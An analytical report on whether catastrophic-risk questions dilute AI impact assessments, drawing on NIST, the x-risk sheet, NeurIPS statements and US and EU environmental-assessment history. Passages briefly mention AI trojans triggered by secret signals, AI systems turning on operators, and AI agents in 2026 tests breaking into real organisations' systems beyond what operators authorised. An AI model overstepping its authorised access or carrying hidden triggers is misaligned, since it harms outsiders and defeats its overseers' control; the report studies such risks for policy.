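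Like the Berkeley group, Chaudhari wanted NIST to address catastrophic risks more fully. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* identified the "harm to a system" item in NIST's draft as the place for such risks, and cited COVID-19 as a warning about failing to prepare for them. Chaudhari added that the wording of voluntary guidance matters because insurers or courts may come to expect organisations to follow it as part of taking due care. A risk that NIST names could therefore become one that a careful company has to consider.

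In July 2024 NIST went further with a profile, or supplement, on generative AI. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, so information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes first. The list also includes harmful bias, privacy, hateful content and environmental effects. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues wanted. The profile doesn't count one risk towards another's score, and an organisation that addresses weapons information still has bias on its list to consider.

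NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It included weapons information even though the research it described had found that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine in planning a biological attack. Those results concern models of that time and may be weak evidence about later ones. But they show that the answer to a question about catastrophic risk can be reassuring as well as worrying.

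Both documents are voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. It also called for the government to evaluate advanced AI for national security risks, including weapons. Although this combination resembles dilution at the level of the institution, the plan's objection to diversity language was political, and there is no sign that adding weapons to a list in 2024 caused it. Anyone who later finds that American organisations pay less attention to bias will have to separate the effect of this political objection from the effect of adding catastrophic risks.

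Barrett and colleagues had recommended a further supplement for general-purpose AI, and Berkeley researchers, including members of the original group, published one in November 2023. It gives developers of general-purpose models more specific tasks, such as setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and using red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system do harm. Thresholds have the advantage of attaching a separate consequence to answers about catastrophic risk. But more specialised tasks are less useful to an official assessing something like a parking system.

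*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing risk management standards predate the most advanced general-purpose models, and that newer safety practices often do not fit established frameworks and may undermine them. If so, adding a few questions to an existing assessment would not be enough. This difficulty also supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against separating the two fields, since methods developed separately may be hard to combine later.

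### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks also helped design the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire that covers only catastrophe and other threats to humanity's future. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers the sheet to people who write papers on AI safety. Seven of its 15 items call for written answers and eight are tick-boxes.

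The first eight items concern the long-term effects of the research. Researchers explain how their work would reduce existential risk, which dangers it addresses directly, and which contributing factors it affects indirectly, such as competitive pressure or a poor safety culture. They also describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick boxes to flag warning signs, such as findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that depends on human reliability.

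The next six items are about whether the work makes AI safer or mainly makes it more capable. Researchers have to explain why it does more for safety and name a way it could bring about dangerous systems sooner. They also tick a box if the work advances ordinary research on AI's abilities. The last item is for anything else, including uncertainties.

None of the items is about discrimination, privacy or any other present harm, so the sheet has roughly the opposite gap to Canada's form. That omission is defensible in an appendix to a safety paper, but it would make the sheet a poor model for a public agency. Much of the sheet is also about the possible benefits of research, which makes it closer to a grant application than to an impact assessment.

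Hendrycks and Mazeika fill out the sheet for five published papers, two of which they co-wrote. One of the two describes a way of teaching software to notice unusual inputs. They suggest this could help people detect misuse of AI, but admit that better detectors could also strengthen totalitarian regimes. Another paper is about finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal sets off. They reason from trojans in self-driving cars, which could kill people on a small scale, to future AI systems that could turn on their operators and kill many more. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, they answer the question about hastening danger with "N/A".

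*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), another paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, also includes the sheet in its appendix. The researchers collected 6,707 questions from forecasting platforms and tested how well language models could predict the answers. They described a scenario in which automated forecasting could prevent mass death by helping political leaders avoid moments that might start a large conflict.

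That may be true, but it is true of almost anything that helps politicians think clearly, and a reviewer can't disprove it. Elsewhere in the appendix, the researchers reported a much more useful measure, calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. It was 17% for one version of their system, which learned partly from human forecasts, and 8% for the human forecasters. Readers can check these figures, which suggest that political leaders would have been better off consulting the human forecasters.

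Even a weak written answer has some value. A researcher who has to write down how a project reduces the risk of catastrophe can't easily give funders and colleagues different explanations, and critics can challenge a specific answer. This depends on someone reading the answers critically. Otherwise, researchers may learn to produce a plausible scenario for any project, even one that has little to do with safety.

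Prize money can add to that temptation. In *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, Hendrycks announced $100,000 in prizes for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Half was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. The announcement did not mention the sheet, and it required entrants to engage with existing arguments, which should have kept out some of the emptier answers. Still, safety advocates paid directly for more writing about catastrophe. The money came from a specialised workshop's own prize fund, so this is weak evidence that anybody wrote less about present harms as a result.

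There is a more technical reason not to copy the safety researchers' tools straight onto a general form. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk with this formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope.

The researchers point out that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is therefore limitless. They intend the formula loosely. Its multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, and the researchers don't use it to score the sheet. But if a designer turned it into a scoring rule, any chance of extinction, however small, would outrank every present harm on the form, and AlgorithmWatch's objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes would apply in full.

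### What researchers wrote about broader impacts

NeurIPS had already tried a much more open question in 2020, when it required researchers to include a statement about the broader impact of their work, both positive and negative. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of these statements in detail in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) followed with a dataset and analysis of all 1,898.

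The researchers wrote about bias, privacy, labour and the environment, among other things, but many of their statements were vague. Some researchers named a broad area their work would affect without explaining how. Others said the consequences depended on how people used their work, or mentioned only benefits. The conference also allowed researchers doing theoretical work to state that it had no foreseeable consequences for society.

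Researchers seem to have put little effort into the statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues report, citing the conference organisers, that about 9% of submissions had no statement and that most of the others had one of about 100 words. They also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. Respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it. The instructions didn't help, because they left researchers unsure whether a bad statement could lead to rejection.

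The conference's instructions did not ask about catastrophe, and many researchers still wrote little of substance about bias. This is some evidence that questions about catastrophe are not the main threat to good answers on present harms. Such questions could still dilute those answers. If the organisers had asked for a sentence on mass casualties within the same 100 words, researchers would probably have had to cut something else. A separate question with its own space would have been less of a problem, though it would still have taken some time to answer.

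The completed x-risk sheets are longer and more specific than many of the NeurIPS broader impact statements, and they admit more possible harms. The format alone doesn't explain the difference, because the sheets come from a few researchers who care a great deal about existential risk, while NeurIPS required its statement from everyone, including people who saw no point in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika might well have written good broader impact statements, and a reluctant researcher could fill in all 15 items on the sheet without saying anything useful.

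### Which questions are speculative

How far the critics' worry about uncheckable answers applies depends on the question.

| Subject | Example of a question | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the model give usable help with making a chemical weapon? | Tests by people who know the relevant chemistry |
| Access | Who can use the model, and can it act on outside computers? | Permissions and network records |
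| Safeguards | Can a determined user get round the model's refusals? | Results of deliberate attacks |
| Imagined futures | In what scenario could this system contribute to mass deaths? | Only whether the story is plausible |

The questions in the first three rows are about a particular system as it is now. Their answers don't give the probability of a catastrophe, because that also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one and what else might prevent it. Tests can also miss abilities that a more skilled tester would have found. But a reviewer can repeat the test or ask for a better one, as they would with a claim about error rates for men and women.

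The last row deserves most of the criticism. An assessor can answer it at any length without learning anything about the system, and a firm can use it to write about distant risks instead of present liabilities. American agencies had a related problem with an old rule that required worst-case analysis in environmental impact statements. Imagining misuses is still useful, because somebody has to think of a misuse before anybody can test for it, but it probably works better for choosing tests than as an answer the organisation submits for review.

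Expert surveys don't remove the difficulty. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting judgements over several rounds. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This is good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a handful of longtermists. But the percentages are still judgements, which was AlgorithmWatch's objection to such figures. An official assessing one system also couldn't do much with a percentage for a whole area of risk.

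During tests in 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools with little supervision, broke into the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation. These breaches were not catastrophes, and nobody can estimate the probability of mass casualties from them. But they show that agents can exceed what their operators authorised and harm outsiders who had no part in the test. An assessor who asks whether a system could do this is asking about something that has already happened, and under NIST's framework, past incidents are part of the evidence for an impact's likelihood.

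The step from these incidents to mass deaths is as speculative as before. A sceptic could also reasonably argue that they were security breaches, which existing security questions could cover. That argument is less convincing, at least in Canada, where the risk questions do not cover a system that acts outside its operators' control. A sensible form could ask whether the system can take unauthorised actions, require evidence for the answer, and rate the possible consequences separately. That question would be useful both to people who worry about extinction and to a hospital that wants to keep an agent out of its patient records.

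### The missing measurement

Neither the proposals nor the studies of broader impact statements measured whether adding catastrophic-risk questions changed how assessors dealt with present harms. Barrett and colleagues made recommendations but reported no trial of them. The x-risk sheet had no questions about present harms, so it could not show whether such questions would receive less attention, and the NeurIPS requirement had no separate catastrophe question whose effect could be studied. NIST's lists include both kinds of risk in one document, but they do not show how an organisation divides its time between them.

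An experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could give a group of assessors the same system and deadline, and add catastrophic-risk questions to the forms of a random half. Reviewers who did not know which form each assessor had received could then compare the accuracy and detail of the answers about discrimination. It would be worth running the experiment once with questions about tested capabilities and once with requests for disaster scenarios, because the two could easily have different effects.

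## The US worst-case rule for environmental impact statements

Nobody has run that experiment on an AI form, but US federal agencies had a similar experience with environmental assessments. From 1979 to 1986 they had to write a "worst case analysis" whenever they couldn't get important information about a project's possible harms. Many agencies and businesses disliked the rule, and the government repealed it, partly because officials thought the analyses took time and diverted assessments from their purpose, which is close to the dilution argument. In 2010 a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico exposed the opposite problem, because the offshore regulator's assessments had not seriously examined a spill of that size.

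### What agencies had to do

NEPA requires an agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project with significant effects, but the Act gives no instructions for effects that nobody can predict. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to write binding regulations. The Council issued them in November 1978. The section on missing information, which the Federal Register (1985) reprints, set out these steps:

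1. The agency states that information is missing or that scientists are uncertain.
2. If the information is essential to a choice among the alternatives, and getting it would not be exorbitantly expensive, the agency gets it.
3. If getting it would be exorbitantly expensive, or if the information is important and nobody knows how to get it, the agency weighs the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
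4. If the agency still wants to go ahead, it includes a worst case analysis and indicates how probable or improbable the worst case is.

An agency therefore had to do a worst case analysis only when it lacked information about a significant harm. A dangerous project with well-understood effects didn't need one. In guidance issued in 1981, the Council gave the example of an agency that didn't know how many young fish a cooling system would suck in. That agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. The Council also asked for a range of likelier and less drastic outcomes.

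The Council later admitted that its records contained no explanation of why it had chosen a worst case analysis. It had apparently wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight. Canada's AI form has much the same weakness today in its rule about unknown answers.

Nicholas Yost, who led the drafting of the 1978 regulations, defended the worst-case rule more fully in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983). He argued that nobody sensible would approve a project likely to cause a catastrophe, so the analysis was mainly useful for unlikely catastrophes. He pointed out that nuclear power plants had a good safety record, but people still didn't build them in the middle of San Francisco.

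The first appeal court to interpret the rule agreed with him. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Army Corps of Engineers wanted to permit a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and argued that it didn't have to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo because such an accident was so unlikely. The court said the Corps should state the probability of the accident and could not leave it out because it was unlikely. The court thought the Corps could produce a useful analysis with its existing model of how oil would spread in the first 24 hours and its data on the bay's tides and currents.

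### The herbicide case

A dispute over weedkiller did the most to discredit the rule. In 1983 the Bureau of Land Management planned to spray 6,000 to 7,000 acres of public forest around Eugene, Oregon, to kill plants that were competing with young conifers. After losing an earlier lawsuit, the Bureau wrote a worst case analysis. The Bureau estimated the highest doses that workers and neighbours might receive if everyone obeyed the labels and warnings, compared these with doses that had produced no visible toxic effects in tests, and concluded that the spraying would not endanger anyone's health.

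However, the Bureau admitted that nobody had shown that those doses would not cause cancer or genetic mutation. It said that without data linking cancer to particular doses, any estimate would be "pure fantasy". In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Watt*, the trial judge, Belloni (1983), found that some credible scientists thought the herbicides might cause cancer at any dose. The Bureau therefore had to assume for the analysis that they were right, describe the consequences, and then explain how likely it thought this was. Belloni thought the Bureau had described the probable consequences when the regulation required the worst ones.

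The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), it stopped all the disputed spraying until the agencies complied. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the agencies had erred by stating that a low enough dose was harmless, which available studies contradicted. That spring another judge, Burns, halted herbicide spraying across a Forest Service region and the Bureau's Oregon districts until there was a worst case analysis. Such orders help explain why agencies had come to hate the rule.

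The Ninth Circuit's opinion also covers a second dispute, which matters more for the argument about present harms. Soon after the Forest Service began spraying in 1979, people in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. County officials asked the Service to delay further spraying. It refused, did no research of its own, and concluded in 1981 that the herbicides would have no significant effect. Paul Merrell, a resident, sued. The court held that the Service could not rely only on safety research others had done to get the chemicals registered, and had to look into the health effects itself.

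The court found that duty in the step of the same regulation that told agencies to obtain missing information. People complaining about illnesses in their own valley therefore won their case under a rule now remembered for hypothetical disasters. They didn't have to prove that the spraying had made anyone ill, only that the Service had failed to investigate whether it had. Critics of catastrophic-risk questions worry that people whom a system harms now will lose standing, but in this case a rule about uncertainty gave such people more standing. The rule helped them only because a court had the power to stop the spraying. A similar question on a form that nobody outside the organisation can challenge would not have helped them.

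### Why the Council repealed the rule

The Council first tried to narrow the rule. In August 1983 it proposed guidance that would require a worst case analysis only for effects above an initial threshold of probability. Yost objected that this would exclude the cases he and his colleagues had written the rule for, including the tanker in Galveston Bay. The Council withdrew the guidance the following February, then asked the public five questions about how agencies should handle missing information. In August 1985 it proposed repealing the requirement and again invited comments.

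| Who responded | To the five questions | To the 1985 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Business and industry | 68 | 81 |
| Public interest groups | 33 | 30 |
| Private citizens | 19 | 39 |
| Federal agencies | 23 | 15 |
| State governments | 16 | 14 |
| Local governments | not listed | 4 |
| Members of Congress or legislative interests | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 161 | 184 |

Most of the first group of respondents described problems with the rule, and most of the second favoured amending it. Businesses and federal agencies, which wanted to build things or had to write the analyses, sent more than half of the responses both times. But the Council's notices don't break opinions down by type of respondent, so it is unclear whether most of the other respondents also wanted change.

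The Council gave several reasons for repeal. The first was that the inquiry had no limit, because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. The Forest Service's later scenario for herbicides in Northern California shows how such variables could accumulate. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), a helicopter accidentally sprayed someone, who then drank contaminated water, ate contaminated food and walked into sprayed land.

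The second reason came from Paul Slovic, an expert on how people perceive and judge risk. He told the Council that the rule had no visible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, so it was unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". This is probably the best criticism of the rule, because analysts with no guidance on where to stop will reach different answers, and a reviewer will have no good way to choose between them.

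Taken literally, though, the remark is too strong. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988) describes a ruling that accepted the Bureau's worst case analysis for a weed-control programme in five states. Courts had already approved worst case analyses for docking facilities and for spraying against gypsy moths, and the Council itself conceded in 1986 that worst case analysis was not impossible. Agencies could evidently write an analysis that satisfied a judge, but that doesn't mean it helped anyone make a decision, which was closer to Slovic's point.

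The Council's third reason was that it thought the Ninth Circuit had required pure conjecture. Courts had traditionally judged impact statements by a "rule of reason", which asked agencies to discuss what they could reasonably foresee. The Council's leading example was *Save Our Ecosystems*, where the Bureau had to assume that herbicides caused cancer although it believed that no credible data supported this. The Council described the Bureau's belief fairly but left out Belloni's finding that some credible scientists believed the opposite, which made the case at least partly a disagreement between experts.

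The Justice Department similarly complained that the court in the earlier herbicide case had ignored a threshold already in the rule. It argued that the rule required a worst case analysis only if the effects were probable enough to be essential to a choice. The Department was defending the agencies in that case, and under its reading the government would have had to do far fewer of these analyses.

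### How good the evidence of diversion was

Only the fourth reason bears directly on dilution. The Council said that lawsuits had forced agencies to spend "substantial time and resources" on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful, and that these analyses diverted the process from its intended purpose.

The Council may well have been right about this, but it offered almost no evidence. In its notices, it didn't count the hours or pages that worst case analyses took up, or name a study of some ordinary harm that an agency cut short to make room for one. Masterman (1989), a lawyer and former senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency, comes closest to describing such a loss in *Worst Case Analysis*. She reports complaints to the Council that agencies were doing worst case analyses at the expense of other potentially useful environmental studies. She also predicted that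 agencies would put their limited resources into analyses they could defend in court and neglect better methods of assessing risk. This is plausible, especially for an agency that has just lost a lawsuit, but she doesn't give figures either.

Yost's figures, however, suggest that the rule rarely applied. Agencies filed 1,033 impact statements in 1981, but that total included drafts, final versions and supplements, so he estimated that they covered fewer than 500 projects. Only a small proportion of these would have needed a worst-case analysis. Opponents of federal projects filed 114 NEPA lawsuits that year, and fewer than five published decisions had involved the worst-case rule since it came into effect.

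By those numbers, the rule rarely led to a published ruling, but they don't measure how long each analysis took or how many agencies wrote one to avoid being sued. Yost was also writing before the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Save Our Ecosystems* and before Burns's order, and he was defending his own work.

One opponent of repeal asked the Council to find out whether agencies were resisting the analysis "because they do not want to admit the adverse impacts of their preferred programs". In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, Tutchton (1989) argued more generally that agencies opposed the rule because it was effective. It made them discuss in public the possibility that a ski resort would kill half of a large deer herd, or that a dam would ruin a famous fishing river, and it gave environmental groups a good way to challenge them in court.

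Tutchton did most of his research while working for the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, so he had a side too. He inferred the motive from who had complained and who had supported the rule, and doesn't cite a document in which an official admits it. The analyses could also have embarrassed agencies and still been a waste of time.

Still, the pattern fits badly with the suspicion that AI companies welcome talk of catastrophe as a distraction. The promoters of dams, ports and spraying programmes apparently disliked discussing catastrophes in documents that their opponents could use in court.

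Impact statements are public, so a researcher could look for better evidence by comparing those written before 1979, while the rule was in force, and after 1986. The researcher could check whether the sections on ordinary pollution, noise and habitat became shorter or vaguer under the rule. None of the notices, articles and opinions on either side of this dispute includes such a comparison.

### What the 1986 rule kept

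The Council published its final version in the Federal Register (1986). An agency still had to disclose that information was missing, and still had to get it if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get it, the statement had to include four things:

- a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
- an explanation of why it mattered
- a summary of the credible scientific evidence
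- the agency's own evaluation of the impacts, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule still covered unlikely catastrophes. It defined "reasonably foreseeable" impacts to include them, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it was not pure conjecture. When the Council proposed the change, it cited the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, and claimed that the new approach would do more to prevent such accidents than the old one.

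The Council set a fairly low standard for "credible", using a dictionary definition, "capable of being believed". It also required agencies to report responsible opposing views as well as their own. Under this version the Bureau would probably still have had to report that some scientists feared that any dose could cause cancer, but it would no longer have had to write part of its analysis as if they were right.

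Tutchton therefore called the change largely semantic and urged courts to interpret it that way. In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss (1988) welcomed the amendment as a real limit on what agencies had to discuss, but doubted it would change much in practice by itself.

The new rule was worse in at least one respect. The old rule required agencies to indicate how probable the worst case was. The new one encouraged them to give a probability if they had reliable figures, but didn't require it. An agency could therefore describe a terrible accident without indicating whether to expect it once in a decade or once in a million years. Safety advocates and people worried about sensational scenarios should both want that figure.

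One commenter on the proposal anticipated the present dispute about AI, wanting the rule to cover chronic harms and less severe but very likely harms as well as unlikely catastrophes. The Council replied that the agency probably wouldn't lack information about a very likely harm, so the ordinary section on environmental consequences would cover it.

This reply is partly convincing. The special procedure supplemented the ordinary section, so the text did not reduce an agency's duty to describe smoke, noise or lost habitat. In this respect it resembles a separate score for catastrophe on an AI assessment form.

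But some harms are both likely and poorly understood. Harm from low doses of a herbicide over many years might be one example, and the illnesses in Five Rivers Valley showed how long an agency could go without looking for it. For an AI system, another would be discrimination against a group whose results nobody has recorded separately. The Council's reply assumed that common harms are usually known, but organisations often know little about common harms they have never tried to measure.

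### The Supreme Court and the mule deer

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst case analyses after the repeal. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier NEPA decisions required, so the Council had no power to abolish the requirement. In one case, the Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort above the Methow Valley in Washington State, where a large herd of mule deer spent the winter. The agency didn't know how badly the resort would affect the deer, and the Ninth Circuit told it to get the information or analyse the worst case.

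In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a ruling that agencies still had to include a worst case analysis. The Court said earlier decisions had required agencies to describe impacts despite uncertainty, but had never required them to use this method. The Council on Environmental Quality had invented the method and could drop it. The Court gave the Council's new regulation substantial deference because the old one had attracted considerable criticism and the Council had a good reason for the change, which was to stop assessments from overemphasising highly speculative harms.

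The Court ruled on whether the Council had acted within its powers for a sensible reason, not on whether questions about catastrophe distort assessments. The justices quoted the Council's claims about wasted time and Slovic's remark in a footnote, but did not need to test either. They also said that the old rule might well have been a permissible way to apply NEPA.

In the same opinion, the Court explained that an impact statement can prevent little, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if every deer would die, as long as it had properly described the danger.

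Five weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. Exxon said it was the first such spill in about 9,000 tanker passages through Prince William Sound. Tutchton saw the disaster as proof that agencies needed worst case analysis, but it better supports a narrower point, that a risk can be tiny for each voyage and still be worth planning for over thousands of voyages. Similarly, an assessor who considers one use of an AI model at a time could miss a risk that is worth planning for when millions of people use it.

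### The spill that the assessments left out

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. By then, the regulations on environmental impact statements had stated for 24 years that an unlikely catastrophe could count as reasonably foreseeable.

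The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had already written a broad impact statement for a five-year leasing programme, another for a group of lease sales, and a shorter document for the sale that included the site. For BP's plan to drill the well, it used a categorical exclusion, which lets an agency skip the assessment for a type of activity that it expects to have no significant effect. The actual spill was about a thousand times larger than the most likely large spill estimated in one of the earlier assessments. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2010 that the agency had put that estimate at 4,600 barrels and expected most of the oil to disperse within ten days.

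BP's exploration plan gave a worst-case discharge of 162,000 barrels a day because separate rules on spill response required such a figure. The company calculated it to plan equipment, but the environmental assessments were based on a much smaller accident.

The Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the Service's practice in August 2010. It recommended that future assessments thoroughly analyze low-probability catastrophic spills and that the regulator reconsider its use of categorical exclusions. The presidential commission on the disaster, which reported in January 2011, wanted the government to put the worst-case figures from companies' response plans into its environmental reviews.

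The regulation referred to catastrophes, so this wasn't structural blindness in the strict sense. But the regulation applied to impacts that an agency considered reasonably foreseeable, and a question about catastrophe has little effect if the organisation answering it can decide that the catastrophe is too unlikely to discuss. The Service relied on a record of mostly small spills in American waters, although a 1979 blowout at the Ixtoc well, in the Mexican part of the same Gulf, had released roughly three million barrels and was credible evidence for a larger scenario.

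We can't conclude that the old worst-case rule would have prevented the spill. The immediate causes were failures in the well and on the rig, which a better impact statement might not have changed. There is also no sign that leaving out catastrophic risks had improved the assessment of ordinary harms. The commission described a regulator with too little money and expertise for its job, and such an agency may assess both kinds of harm badly.

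### A catastrophe study that agencies can reuse

The regulator's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, took up the Council's recommendation in a way that addressed some of the old complaints about time. It wrote a separate analysis of a catastrophic spill in the Gulf, first as an appendix to its statement on lease sales from 2012 to 2017 and later as a standalone report. The analysis covers four phases of a hypothetical blowout: the initial accident, the spill at sea, the oil's arrival on shore, and the long recovery. In the deepwater scenario, 30,000 to 60,000 barrels escape each day for three to four months, a total of 2.7 to 7.2 million barrels.

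When the Bureau assesses a new lease sale, it can refer to this study instead of inventing a new disaster. The main statement can then concentrate on the effects the Bureau expects, such as noise, discharges and damage to the seabed. The study also avoids the limitless inquiry that the Council complained about in 1985, because it fixes the size of the accident in advance and bases it on a real event.

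A shared study has drawbacks. Readers may never open a separate report, someone has to keep it up to date, and a general scenario can't reveal that a particular well is badly designed. An AI version would have the same limits. One careful set of tests on a general-purpose model could save a hundred departments from repeating them, but they wouldn't show any department who had access to the model in its own office. Even so, of all the arrangements in this history, a shared study, which could form the second stage of a tiered assessment, seems the least likely to take effort away from ordinary harms.

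### The law since 2025

The Council kept the wording about unlikely catastrophes when it rewrote its regulations in 2020 and 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Carter order the regulations were based on, and the Council then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures, and no government-wide regulation requires them to consider low-probability catastrophes.

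The National Environmental Policy Act still applies. Since Congress amended it in 2023, it has required statements to cover "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects", but it doesn't specify whether a very unlikely disaster counts. Opponents of a project can argue in court that it does. That argument will probably be harder to win than before, because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far an assessment should go.

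The 2023 amendments also limit most impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects. The 1978 regulations had set the same lengths as a norm, and the 2020 rewrite made them firm limits unless a senior official approved a longer statement. With a firm limit, each page on catastrophe can displace a page on something else, so the dilution argument is stronger now than it was in 1985. However, appendices don't count towards the limit, so an agency can still put a catastrophe study there.

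## The EU's requirement to assess major accidents and disasters

Since May 2017, the EU has required developers whose projects need an environmental impact assessment to describe the effects of any major accidents and disasters relevant to the project. This is more routine than the American requirement, under which agencies had to write a worst case analysis only when they lacked information about a serious harm. The EU requirement is probably the closest parallel to adding a catastrophic-risk question to an existing AI form, because assessors must still cover pollution, noise, wildlife and the other ordinary topics.

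### What the directive added

In an EU assessment, the developer writes a report, other authorities and the public comment on it, and the authority deciding on the project examines everything and reaches a reasoned conclusion. The report describes the project's "likely significant effects" on human health, wildlife, soil, water, air, climate, property, heritage and landscape.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires environmental impact assessments to cover, where relevant, the effects expected from "the vulnerability of the project to risks of major accidents and/or disasters". The developer must describe the expected harm and, where appropriate, the measures to prevent or reduce it and the emergency plans. Accident risk is also one of the criteria for deciding whether a smaller project needs an assessment. The preamble states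 that such risks had become more important in policy making, and gives flooding, sea level rise and earthquakes as examples.

Like NIST's framework, the directive has no points or total, so any dilution would have to come from people's time and attention.

### Likely effects of unlikely events

Andrew Mahon, an environmental consultant, wrote on his professional institute's website that assessors were used to considering "likely" effects, but the new rule seemed to require them to consider events that almost certainly wouldn't happen. If "likely" applied to the whole chain of events, a developer could leave out nearly every disaster.

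It makes more sense to split the chain in two:

chance of serious harm = chance of the accident × chance of serious harm if the accident happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storage tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding in any year, and that an explosion would have an 80% chance of killing a neighbour. The overall chance of such a death is 1 in 12,500 a year. That is unlikely, but there is good reason to discuss the tank because the harm is likely if it explodes. Mahon reads the rule in much this way. He thinks assessors should look for very improbable hazards that would have significant effects if they occurred, and then check that the project's safeguards leave no gaps.

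Mahon found a second ambiguity. The key phrase is about the project's vulnerability, so it clearly covers a river flooding a chemical works, but less clearly covers a chemical works that explodes by itself. He thought the law should cover both, partly because the directive mentions EU safety laws on dangerous substances and nuclear plants. The question about malicious actors on Canada's AI form has a similar problem. An AI form meant to cover catastrophes should include an explicit question about whether the system could cause one.

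### House fires and fuel spills

More worryingly, Mahon reported that some early assessments had chapters on accidents and disasters "apparently because the topic exists, rather than it being relevant". His example was an urban development's chapter, which covered possible house fires and fuel spills after traffic accidents.

He doesn't name the development or count such chapters, so it is hard to know how common they were. According to Mahon, early assessments tended to take a list of accident types, sometimes from the British government's register of civil emergencies, and evaluate the development against it. Assessors working through such a list would probably find something to write about even a housing estate, so the result isn't surprising.

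When an assessor fills the section on major accidents with minor ones, the time spent produces no good analysis of either catastrophe or ordinary harm. A resident worried about an explosion at a nearby refinery learns nothing from a paragraph about kitchen fires. Someone worried about the local stream doesn't learn much either, because fuel spills belong in the chapter on water. This differs from the loss that ethics scholars fear, in which good analysis of catastrophe replaces good analysis of ordinary harm. It also isn't structural blindness, since the report has a heading for catastrophe. A reviewer who checks only that each heading has text under it would find nothing wrong.

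The same could easily happen with an AI impact assessment form. For example, an official assessing parking-appeals software might write under "catastrophic risk" that a power cut could delay some decisions.

Mahon feared that such chapters would be hard to remove once they became normal. He proposed scoping the topic out wherever no major accident was relevant.

### How the IEMA primer works

The Institute of Environmental Management and Assessment (IEMA), the UK's professional body for this work, tried to explain how to do that in *Major Accidents and Disasters in EIA* (2020), a primer written with the engineering firm Arup. The primer came out more than three years after the rule took effect, and IEMA's lead on impact assessment acknowledged that guidance had been lacking.

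The primer starts by defining a major accident as one that threatens serious harm to people or the environment and takes more resources to manage than the developer and its contractors have. This definition would have excluded the fuel spills, because it doesn't cover a spill that the site crew can clean up by themselves.

Screening comes first and should take little effort. The assessor considers three questions:

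1. Could the development itself cause a major accident or disaster?
2. Could an outside hazard, such as a flood or a neighbouring chemical plant, cause one at the development?
3. If a disaster happened outside, would the development make the harm worse?

At the next stage, scoping, the assessor decides whether the topic needs a full assessment. The assessor can leave it out if no path connects a hazard to anyone or anything it could seriously harm, or if existing design measures, laws or other chapters already deal with every possible major accident. Either reason must be supported with evidence. If there is any uncertainty, the topic must stay in, whereas Canada's AI form treats unknown answers in roughly the opposite way.

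If major accidents and disasters stay within the scope of the assessment, it concentrates on unlikely events with severe consequences. It excludes minor events. It also excludes events that are both likely and severe, because designers should already have removed them and the authority would probably refuse a project that still had them.

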